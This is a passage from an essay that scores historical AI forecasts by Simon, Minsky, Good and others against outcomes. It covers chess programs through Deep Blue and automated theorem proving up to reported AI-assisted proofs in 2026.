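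The comparative-advantage passage does not show this by itself, because the principle applies just as well when machines are better at everything. Simon also said explicitly that machines would be *technologically* capable of any work, while people would keep certain jobs for *economic* reasons. In his other 1960 essay, he predicted that the technical ability to replace people in every function in an organization would arrive in "much less than twenty-five years". He also said it would be surprising if nobody had duplicated the brain's problem-solving and information-handling abilities within a decade, though he thought eyes, hands and legs were much further off. The best argument for caution is that "any work" might mean a separate machine for each kind of work, rather than a single machine with general intelligence.

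The forecast of technical capability failed even on that weaker reading. No collection of machines in 1980 could do every kind of work that a person could do, and none can at the end of 2026, so the lateness ratio is at least 3.3. The ratio for the ten-year forecast about the brain's abilities is at least 6.6, unless present language models count as duplicating those abilities.

The forecast about jobs did much better. Langlois, writing in 2002, thought the predictions in the other essay held up remarkably well. Simon had foreseen people moving out of assembly work and routine maintenance and into design, management and personal service, which Langlois recognized as the service economy. "Met" seems fair for the broad pattern, but Simon's reason for it was wrong. He expected that computers would be able to deal with employees' grievances but would have more valuable uses elsewhere, so managers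 would keep doing it. In 1980 managers still did it because no computer could.

He was also right about the order in which machines would improve. By 1983 he had told an audience in New York that it was much easier to automate a college professor or a businessman than a bulldozer operator (Staples, *Computer Intelligence*, 1983).

### How much work machines can do in 2026

Part of Simon's claim can now be measured. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, can do economically valuable remote work. The test consists of 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, collected from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the agent's result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least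 as good. Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464* lists architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications among the projects.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1 per cent in Clark's account. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The top score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, but the best agent still falls short of the professional on nearly three projects in five.

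Even a perfect score on the index would not fulfil Simon's prediction, because the index covers only work that a person can do at a computer and deliver over the internet. It leaves out nursing, plumbing, cooking, driving and all other work that requires someone to be physically present. Freelance projects are also self-contained and end with a finished product, whereas much office work involves keeping a department running for years, dealing with colleagues and answering for what goes wrong. The index omits most of the jobs that Simon expected people to keep longest, so it measures progress on the part of his forecast that he thought easiest. He had expected machines to master that part by about 1970.

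### Minsky's statements of 1961 and 1967

In 1961, when he was 33, Marvin Minsky wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. This forecast is almost impossible to score because "may" allows for either outcome. If we read "may" as "will" and "our lifetime" as Minsky's own, the forecast had failed by the time he died in 2016.

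Minsky was similarly careful about dates in a panel discussion the same year. He said he would bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. He even thought it possible, though he doubted it, that with a larger memory the machine could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and had told the audience he was no expert on computers, replied that these were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?"

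In 1967 Minsky was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this should have happened between 1992 and 1997, and it plainly did not. However, his wording is softer than Simon's. One can argue that by 2026 machines were doing useful work in nearly every intellectual field, which would make the ratio of actual to predicted time 2.0 to 2.4. It is harder to argue that the problem is "substantially solved" when the best agents fail most of a set of ordinary freelance projects.

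### The quotation in Life magazine

The most notorious forecast attributed to Minsky may not be his. In November 1970, Life magazine published Brad Darrach's "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", an article about a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach wrote that Minsky had recently told him, "with quiet certitude", that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. A few months after it began to educate itself, it would reach genius level, and a few months later its powers would be incalculable.

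Muehlhauser collected the evidence against the quotation. According to the histories he consulted, Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In the interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, although the laboratory was changing computers throughout his visit and never showed him a demonstration.

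The article has other errors that don't depend on anyone's memory. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor, but Darrach wrote that, with the right equipment and basic instructions, it could travel about the moon for months without guidance from Earth, laying plank bridges over crevices.

There is also some reason to believe Darrach. He attributed the words to Minsky by name, and Minsky could contradict him. He reported that other researchers thought Minsky's timetable somewhat wishful and often replied "give us 15 years," a detail that a reporter inventing a consensus would hardly have needed. The general outlook in the quotation resembles Minsky's in 1967. Minsky's rebuttal might settle what he objected to, but it seems to be lost. Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anybody had a copy.

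On balance, the quotation is too doubtful to count as Minsky's forecast. Three to eight years is far shorter than the generation he had allowed three years earlier, and the main source for the quotation is an article that is unreliable on facts anyone could check. Minsky disowned the statement when it appeared, before any of its dates had passed, so he wasn't trying to escape a failed prediction, though its extravagance may have embarrassed him. If he did say it, the forecast was missed with a ratio of at least 7, even allowing the full eight years.

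Some of his contemporaries were much less definite. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that an Air Force study group expected it to be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. He supposed this would leave about fifteen years for people and computers to work as partners, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". John McCarthy gave a similar range in 1977, five to 500 years. He said AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

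Only a machine built by 1982 could have proved McCarthy's range wrong before 2477, so the range predicted very little. It was still much more cautious than his earlier goal, if the roboticist Hans Moravec was right that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

### I. J. Good's moving date

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good gave more numbers than any of them, and kept giving them. Muehlhauser quotes four estimates:

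| Year | What Good expected | Date | Years ahead | Lateness ratio at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1979, or between 1972 and 1989 | 20 | More than 3.3 |
| 1962 | A machine that designs better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 | More than 4 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probable than not | By the end of 2000 | 35 | More than 1.7 |
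| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take ten years | 24 | More than 2.3 |

The targets differ slightly. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, which is much more than a useful brain. But from the start he expected the useful brain to lead quickly to the rest. People would use it to design a better machine, an "explosion" would follow, and nobody would need to work any more. In the ratios, that whole outcome counts as the forecast.

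Good was unusually clear about his uncertainty. In 1959 he estimated that the machine would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. That estimate was conditional on the machine existing within a century, which he called odds-on. If odds-on meant a 60 per cent chance, and half of that fell within the first 20 years, he was giving the machine only a 30 per cent chance of existing by 1979. The estimate was still too early, but that should count against him less than if he had simply said 1979.

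In 1962, Good reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a human baby would then cost many times more, and one equivalent to a baby Newton only a little more than that. He guessed that the total would be about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. AI did not develop in that order, as machines learned to hold a convincing conversation without anyone first building one with a lizard's intelligence.

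Between 1962 and 1970, Good postponed his predicted date for the machine by 16 years. His 1965 statement that it would probably exist by 2000 isn't clearly part of that change, since he could have said the same while still expecting it in 1978. Good did at least publish a revised date, whereas Simon was still defending his 1957 predictions four decades later.

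## Chess: from the ten-year forecast of 1957 to Deep Blue

Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion is the easiest of his four to score, because chess has champions, ratings and recorded results. Many researchers also believed that a machine would need much of what makes people intelligent to play really well, so forecasts about chess tended to imply forecasts about what else such a machine could do.

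Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, gave several reasons for starting with chess. Its moves and aim are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor too difficult to solve, and its separate squares and pieces suit a digital computer. People also generally believe that playing chess well requires thinking, so a program that played well would force them either "to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow their definition of thinking. Shannon granted that chess perhaps had no practical importance, but he hoped that solving it would help with other problems, such as translation, logical deduction and simple military decisions.

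### How a chess program chooses a move

Shannon estimated that a program would have to examine 10^120 lines of play to work out the perfect first move. At a million lines a second, that would take more than 10^90 years. A practical program looks ahead only a limited number of moves and then estimates who is winning.

The estimate comes from an evaluation function. In Shannon's example, a queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The program subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and then subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way.

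The program chooses a move by assuming that the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the program. Shannon drew a small example in which White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine final positions. After Black's best reply, the first of White's moves is worth +1, the second −7 and the third −6, so White plays the first.

Programmers call one move by one side a ply. Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to evaluate, but alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip some of them without changing the answer. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program has calculated that the first move is worth +1 to White. If the first reply it checks to the second move leads to −7, it can skip the other two replies, because White already does better with the first move. If the same happens with the third move,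 the program evaluates five positions instead of nine.

The saving is largest when the program happens to look at the best moves first. With *b* legal moves at each turn and an even number of plies *d*, the number of positions then falls from *b*^*d* to 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1. For 30 legal moves:

| Plies | Positions without pruning | Positions with the best possible pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 59 |
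| 4 | 810,000 | 1,799 |
| 6 | 729 million | 53,999 |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 48.6 million |

At a million positions a second, the ten-ply search takes 49 seconds instead of 19 years. In practice programs don't order the moves perfectly, but they add other shortcuts. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) estimates that IBM's Deep Blue searched an effective four or five moves at each ply and examined about 18 billion positions in three minutes. That many positions cover about fifteen plies or more at four or five moves per ply, compared with only about seven without any pruning.

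Shannon and Turing did not have alpha-beta pruning. The Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon* quotes John McCarthy's observation that the early chess programmers failed to notice this method, although people use it when they play.

### Shannon and Turing on good play

Shannon thought that a program searching every move to a fixed depth, which he called type A, would be slow and weak. He had more faith in type B, which follows only the forceful lines and stops at quiet positions, and he believed it would play "a fairly strong game" at about human speed. He gave no date, so there is no lateness ratio. Programs did become strong, but not quite by the method he preferred. UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), a set of course notes, records that programmers began switching from type B back to type A after a program called Chess 4.0 won using type A. Shannon had also considered building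 a special computer for chess but dismissed the idea because of the cost. Two of the most important later machines, Belle and Deep Blue, used that kind of hardware.

Turing had suggested by 1945 that computers would "play very good chess", according to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*. In 1948 he and the economist David Champernowne devised a chess program that no existing computer could run, so Turing worked out its moves by hand, taking more than half an hour over each. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Turochamp* reports that it beat Champernowne's wife, a beginner, and lost to a colleague of Turing's in 1952.

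In *Chess* (1953), Turing called his chess program a caricature of his own play. He rejected the popular argument that nobody can program a machine to play better than they do themselves, comparing it to the belief that no animal can swallow one heavier than itself. He said a fast machine might look one move further ahead than its programmer. But he didn't expect speed to help enormously. He guessed that a person needed 45 seconds to count the 30 legal moves in a position and a machine needed one second. Turing was right that a machine could outplay its programmers, but far too cautious about how much speed would help.

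### The ten-year forecast and Levy's bet

Simon based his forecast on a chess program he was developing with Newell and Shaw. Hans Berliner, a strong player who later wrote chess programs, read their reports and laughed. He saw nothing in them like the play needed even at master level, and the program had never played a tournament game.

In 1967, when the ten years ran out, the best chess program was MacHack VI, written by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That year it became the first program to play people in a tournament, and it earned a rating of 1400, which the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* equates with a good high-school player. The world champion was rated at least 1,200 points higher, a gap at which the weaker player can expect to score about one point in a thousand games. Simon's forecast therefore missed by a very wide margin. Deep Blue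 won in 1997, 40 years after the forecast instead of ten, which gives a lateness ratio of 4.

Berliner later discussed the forecast with Simon, who told him that such predictions were important because they galvanized the field toward certain goals. That is a reasonable defence of announcing a goal, but it doesn't explain the choice of ten years.

McCarthy made a much more modest forecast in 1968. After losing a friendly game to David Levy, a young Scottish champion, at a workshop in Edinburgh, he said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet against it. Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* puts the original stake at £500, which more than doubled when three other researchers joined McCarthy's side. In 1978 Levy played the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto and won by 3½ points to 1½. Three of the four researchers paid promptly, but the fourth, Edward Kozdrowicki, ignored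 Levy's letters.

Levy won another bet in 1984 against the program Cray Blitz. In December 1989 he lost 0–4 to Deep Thought, a machine whose designers had started at Carnegie Mellon University. McCarthy's prediction therefore has a lateness ratio of 2.1. The result may slightly overstate the machine's strength, since Levy hadn't competed seriously for more than ten years, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989*.

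### The pessimists

Levy's judgement was excellent for ten years ahead but poor beyond that. In a 1973 passage reproduced on PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site, he wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. He was right by a year. He was also tempted to speculate that no program would become an International Master before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Programs passed the usual strength of an International Master in the 1980s, and a computer beat the world champion 24 years after Levy wrote. He based his speculation on the lack of conceptual progress over two decades, but programs were able to improve a great deal without much of it.

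Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program that only played chess would be able to beat every human player. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry. He set no deadline, but Deep Blue disproved the forecast within 18 years.

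In 1984, 13 years before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a panel of experts at a computing conference still could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

### What the ratings would have predicted

By then anyone could have plotted the programs' ratings. The figures below are rough because they come from different lists and two are estimated from match scores.

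| Year | Program | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | MacHack VI | 1400 | Computer History Museum |
| 1970 | MacHack | About 1600 | Communications of the ACM |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | About 2200 | Score against Levy, if he played at about 2350 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2263 | A post in the Computer Chess Club Archives |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2550 | *ACM ComputerChessWall*, a history of computer tournaments |
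| 1997 | Deep Blue | About 2850 | Score against Kasparov, if he played at about 2800 |

If a program needed a rating of 2800 to become champion, a forecaster in 1980 who extended the line from MacHack to Chess 4.7, a gain of 73 points a year, would have predicted a computer champion in 1986, eleven years too early. If Chess 4.7 was really playing at 2100, the line gives 1989. By 1990, the line from MacHack to Deep Thought rose 55 points a year and gave a date of about 1993, four years too early. Both dates were too early because progress slowed as programs approached that level, to roughly 33 points a year between 1988 and 1997. American ratings also ran somewhat higher than international ones, so Deep Thought was probably a little further from Kasparov than the table suggests.

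Two published extrapolations did better than these lines. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Ray Kurzweil used the rise in ratings to forecast a computer champion by about 1998. His lateness ratio, counted from the year of publication, is 7 ÷ 8, or 0.88. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) report in *Forecasting AI Progress* that the 1995 first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook extended the ratings from 1965 onwards and arrived at exactly 1997. Getting the exact year took some luck, because the answer depends heavily on which data points the forecaster uses.

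These forecasters had the advantage of predicting over shorter periods than Simon, and they also had better evidence. In 1957 there were only a few programs, which played badly, and no series of measurements to extrapolate. Nobody knew which method would eventually match the best players. By the 1980s programmers had a method that got stronger as computers got faster. Chess 4.5, in the 1970s, examined between 270 and 600 positions a second, while Deep Blue examined 100 to 200 million. At Deep Blue's rate of pruning, that difference allows a search eight or nine plies deeper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think most other AI forecasts have done worse partly because their targets were far less specific than a chess rating. The success of the chess forecasts is therefore weak evidence that anyone can extrapolate a date for human-level machine intelligence, which has no agreed scale.

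### What beat Kasparov

Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov by 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½. It had 480 specially made chess chips spread over 30 processors (Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*). Kasparov contributed to his narrow defeat. He resigned the second game in a position that people following on the internet showed he could have drawn, and a draw there would have levelled the match. In the last game he played an opening he had not used since 1982 and made a mistake on his seventh move. But programs soon improved enough to remove any doubt about the wider forecast, and ChessBase now rates the best of them at almost 4000.

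IBM attributed the win mainly to its fast parallel computer. The American grandmaster Yasser Seirawan agreed that "brute calculating ability" had beaten the champion, and thought such a defeat was inevitable, whether it came in 1997 or 2007.

Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata disagreed. They pointed out that Deep Blue was only about twice as fast in 1997 as in 1996. With four or five moves to consider at each ply, doubling the speed deepens the search by roughly half a ply. Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters watching the match noticed a change in the quality of its play. Simon and Munakata attributed this to better chess knowledge, which included a large store of openings, more accurate evaluations, and an ability to recognise types of position and weigh their features accordingly. A bishop, for instance, may be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another.

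Simon and Munakata argue persuasively that knowledge mattered more than speed in Deep Blue's improvement between 1996 and 1997, though two six-game matches are a small sample. Their argument doesn't show that knowledge mattered more overall, because the 1996 machine was already strong enough to take two points from Kasparov, and much of that strength came from fifty years of faster hardware. Simon also had a stake in the answer, since his 1957 forecast rested on human-style heuristic search. He and Munakata estimated that a human player almost never examines more than 1,000 branches before choosing a move, while Deep Blue examined billions of positions. The win Simon forecast took forty years instead of ten, a ratio of 4, and was only partly due to the method he expected.

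### What did not follow from chess

In 1989, after beating Deep Thought, Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and literature. He thought this was impossible. Hofstadter had made nearly the same connection between chess and the rest of intelligence. Deep Blue could do none of those things when it won, and Hoekenga found that no other computer could ten years later.

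Most people stopped regarding strong chess as proof of thinking, which was the second of the two reactions Shannon had allowed for if a machine played well. Simon and Munakata now placed grandmaster chess near the top of the "moderately difficult" tasks and said that computers remained far behind people in complex everyday surroundings. The methods didn't transfer far either. McCarthy noted that the ideas that worked for chess were inadequate for the board game go, because chess programs depend on cutting the number of moves worth considering to a handful.

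Simon and Munakata thought, correctly, that people could not keep supplying the patterns for harder problems by hand, and that programs would have to learn them. Language models that learned their patterns this way, and could discuss books and write plays, appeared about 25 years after the match.

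## Mathematical discovery: from the Logic Theorist to the proofs of 2026

Simon predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem by November 1967. This is harder to score than his chess prediction because mathematics has no champion to beat and no rating list. A computer first did this in the 1960s, in 1996 or in 2026, depending on how one reads "discover", "prove" and "important".

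### How the Logic Theorist found proofs

The prediction rested largely on the Logic Theorist. Newell, Shaw and Simon gave this program the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and set it to prove theorems from the same book. Simon's memoir *Allen Newell* (1997) dates the first simulation by hand to December 1955. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) dates the first proof on a computer to 9 August 1956.

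The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove, looking for something easier that would be enough to prove it. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes four methods. In substitution, the program looked for a known theorem that turned into the desired one when other expressions replaced its variables. In detachment, to prove B, it looked for a known theorem "A implies B" and tried to prove A. The two chaining methods were for goals of the form "a implies c". If the program already knew "a implies b", it tried to prove "b implies c", and if it knew "b implies c", it tried to prove "a implies b".

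Their example is the theorem "p implies p", where p can be any statement:

1. The program tries substitution and finds no theorem similar enough.
2. It tries detachment. It can obtain "p implies (p implies p)", so a proof of p would be enough. But p may be false, so nobody can prove it, and this is a dead end.
3. It tries chaining. It knows "p implies (p or p)", so it only needs "(p or p) implies p". That is an axiom, and the proof is complete.

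The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*, about half of them in less than a minute each. A few took between 15 and 45 minutes. It stored every theorem it proved and relied heavily on these in later proofs. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, but failed when it had only the axioms.

History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that the Logic Theorist found a new and better proof of Theorem 2.85. The theorem itself was not new, since it dated from 1910. The program's makers wrote a short article naming it as co-author, but the Journal of Symbolic Logic was unwilling to publish the article, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*.

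### Wang's faster programs

Newell and colleagues estimated that the main exhaustive method they had devised would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. They took this as evidence that success depended on the kind of heuristics people use. The logician Hao Wang soon showed that they had compared their program with a poor alternative. His *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) reports that an IBM 704 proved 220 theorems of *Principia Mathematica* in three minutes. *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* (Cook 2011) confirms that these were all the book's theorems in propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The IBM machine was only a few times faster than the RAND computer that had run the Logic Theorist.

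Wang's program took a formula apart by fixed rules until only single variables were left, then checked whether the formula could be false. It did not imitate a person looking for a proof. For example, "p implies p" could be false only if p were both true and false, so it is a theorem. Proving this takes one step and needs no stored theorems. In propositional logic, the method always ends with the right answer.

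Wang went on to prove more than a hundred theorems in a richer logic. In lectures reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers*, he said that a newer IBM computer had proved 376 theorems in nine minutes, after he had spent seven hours coding them. He called the results so far "slight", but he too expected machine proofs of difficult new theorems "in the not too remote future". That forecast can't be scored because it has no date. Wang's success is also weaker evidence about the rest of mathematics, because Turing and Alonzo Church had proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide every question in the richer logic. Programs still needed some way of choosing where to look for a proof.

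### Candidates from the 1960s to 1996

The only serious candidate near the deadline came from SAM (semi-automated mathematics), a system that showed its deductions on a screen and let a user step in. During work on lattices, algebraic structures with two operations that behave somewhat like "and" and "or", a user noticed that SAM had derived a formula that settled an open question from a recent paper. Mathematicians call the result SAM's lemma. The run dates from the mid-1960s and the group published the result in 1969, which gives a lateness ratio of 1.2 by publication date and perhaps just under 1 by the date of the run. The result was new, but it was small and technical, and a person recognised its value.

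The four-colour theorem was certainly important. It says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour, and it had been open since 1852. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and used more than a thousand hours of computer time to check them. Mathematicians argued over whether this was a proof, and the journal's editors wanted an independent program to confirm the result. The ratio is 1.9 if a computer only has to do an indispensable part of the proof. But Appel and Haken devised the strategy, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the computer discovered anything.

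Douglas Lenat's program AM, which he completed at Stanford the same year, had the opposite strengths. It could propose conjectures but could not prove anything. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets, and some 250 heuristics for inventing new concepts, finding examples and judging what was interesting. It rediscovered numbers, multiplication and primes, and then Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

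How much AM discovered is doubtful. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna pointed out discrepancies between Lenat's description and the program itself, and argued that some of the heuristics were so specialised that they nearly contained the discoveries. That year Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed AM's results to the way it stored each concept as a short program in Lisp. Because Lisp has close ties to mathematics, small random changes to these programs often produced another meaningful concept. For example, if the test for whether two lists are identical no longer compares their items, it tests only whether they have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. AM soon ran out of changes that produced meaningful concepts.

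Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also revise its own heuristics. It designed fleets that won a national tournament for a space-war game in 1981 and 1982, although Lenat reviewed its results every day and gave himself 60 per cent of the credit. It produced no important theorem, and Lenat moved on to Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense.

The Robbins conjecture is the first case where a computer found the missing proof of a problem that good mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. It concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" (written +) and "not" (written n). In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define it. Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The third is

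n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Every Boolean algebra obeys these equations, but neither Robbins nor the logician Alfred Tarski could determine whether anything else does. In the 1980s Steve Winker showed that an algebra obeying them must be Boolean if it contains two elements c and d for which c + d = c, or for which a slightly weaker relation holds.

William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave the problem to his program EQP. It combined equations to derive new ones, used them to simplify one another and discarded any that grew too long. EQP had built-in rules for order and grouping, so it avoided repeating work on sums that differed only in arrangement. In October 1996, after about eight days of computing, it derived the relation required for the proof. This showed that the conjecture, which had been open for more than sixty years, was true, and the proof was short enough for people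 to check by hand.

McCune chose EQP's search settings, but nobody specified how the argument should go. The lateness ratio is 3.9. The result fits the prediction least well on the word "important", since little else in mathematics depended on the answer. The success also did not spread quickly. Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving* judged that no such system since the 1950s had achieved widespread success in mathematics.

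### The results of 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a clearly important result. One of its internal models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did a little better by rescaling the grid. The number 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², so a point inside a large grid has twelve others at distance 5, and shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns those into unit distances. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than this method, meaning that the number of pairs would never exceed n raised to a power that tends to 1 as n grows.

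The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. It replaced the whole-number grid with much more complicated number systems, whose existence algebraic number theorists had established decades earlier. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is tiny in practice, since n^0.014 reaches ten only at about 10^71 points, but any such δ refutes the conjecture.

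In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues published a simplified proof that they had checked themselves, along with their separate opinions of it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version in Lean, a language that makes every step explicit enough for a computer to check. The Lean version assumes two older theorems without proving them.

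Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, would have recommended the paper to the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". But he was relieved that the result was a disproof, because he could more easily imagine a machine finding a counterexample without a major new idea. He guesses that an expert would have needed only a few hints to find it. The first would have been to look for a counterexample, which had never occurred to Gowers. Thomas Bloom adds that few people both knew the relevant number theory and were willing to spend months trying to refute something Erdős believed.

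AI solved harder problems within months. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) records that in September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven million-dollar Millennium problems, which asks whether smooth motion of a fluid in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's paper ran to 166 pages, and the company verified it in Lean in 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that the same work would take people roughly 132,800 hours. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had worked through an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

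A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, and this gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper.

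Nobody could read that, so computers checked it. Such a check could mislead if the code contained a false step, or if it correctly proved something other than the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addresses both possibilities. Volunteers compared Alpöge's theorem with the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Lean's shared library, and two separate tools found them identical. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, one of them in 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

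On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. It also passed the checks in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Understanding the proof took longer. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers was 265 pages long on 22 November and still lacked full proofs of thirteen steps.

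In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that the model could not have found the proof alone, because Alpöge guided it for months. Alpöge says that he supplied the starting ideas and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof is therefore a joint discovery, and the unit distance result, which the model produced in one attempt, is the cleaner test of Simon's forecast.

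### Scoring the prediction

| What the prediction requires | Result that meets it | Year | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new theorem of any size | SAM's lemma | 1969 | 1.2 |
| An important theorem, with a computer doing part of the proof | Four-colour theorem | 1976 | 1.9 |
| A well-known open problem, with a computer finding the missing proof | Robbins conjecture | 1996 | 3.9 |
| A problem central to its field, with a computer finding the whole argument | Unit distance conjecture | 2026 | 6.9 |
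| A computer that also chooses the question | None of these | | More than 6.9 |

The last reading seems too strict, because mathematicians get credit for theorems that answer other people's questions, and in the unit distance case the model reached an answer that hardly any expert had believed. The first two readings are too generous, because each leaves out one of Simon's words. The two remaining candidates are Robbins and unit distance, with ratios of 3.9 and 6.9. Unit distance is the safer choice, since an audience in 1957 would probably have taken "important" to mean a theorem that mathematicians outside a small speciality cared about. The forecast missed its deadline by decades on either reading.

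By 2026 some forecasters were making the opposite mistake and underestimating the pace of progress. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A panel of forecasters with strong records gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The panel may have been unlucky, but Tao's date was more than two decades too late.

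Simon was closer about the method than about the date, but only partly right. EQP searched uniformly, which no person would have the patience to do. The 2026 models came closer to what he had in mind, at least on the surface. The unit distance model's written reasoning includes the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look", a rule of thumb for where to search, much like those in the Logic Theorist. But the model acquired its rules through training, whereas Simon and his colleagues wrote their program's rules themselves.

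## Machine translation and speech recognition

### Sixty sentences in New York

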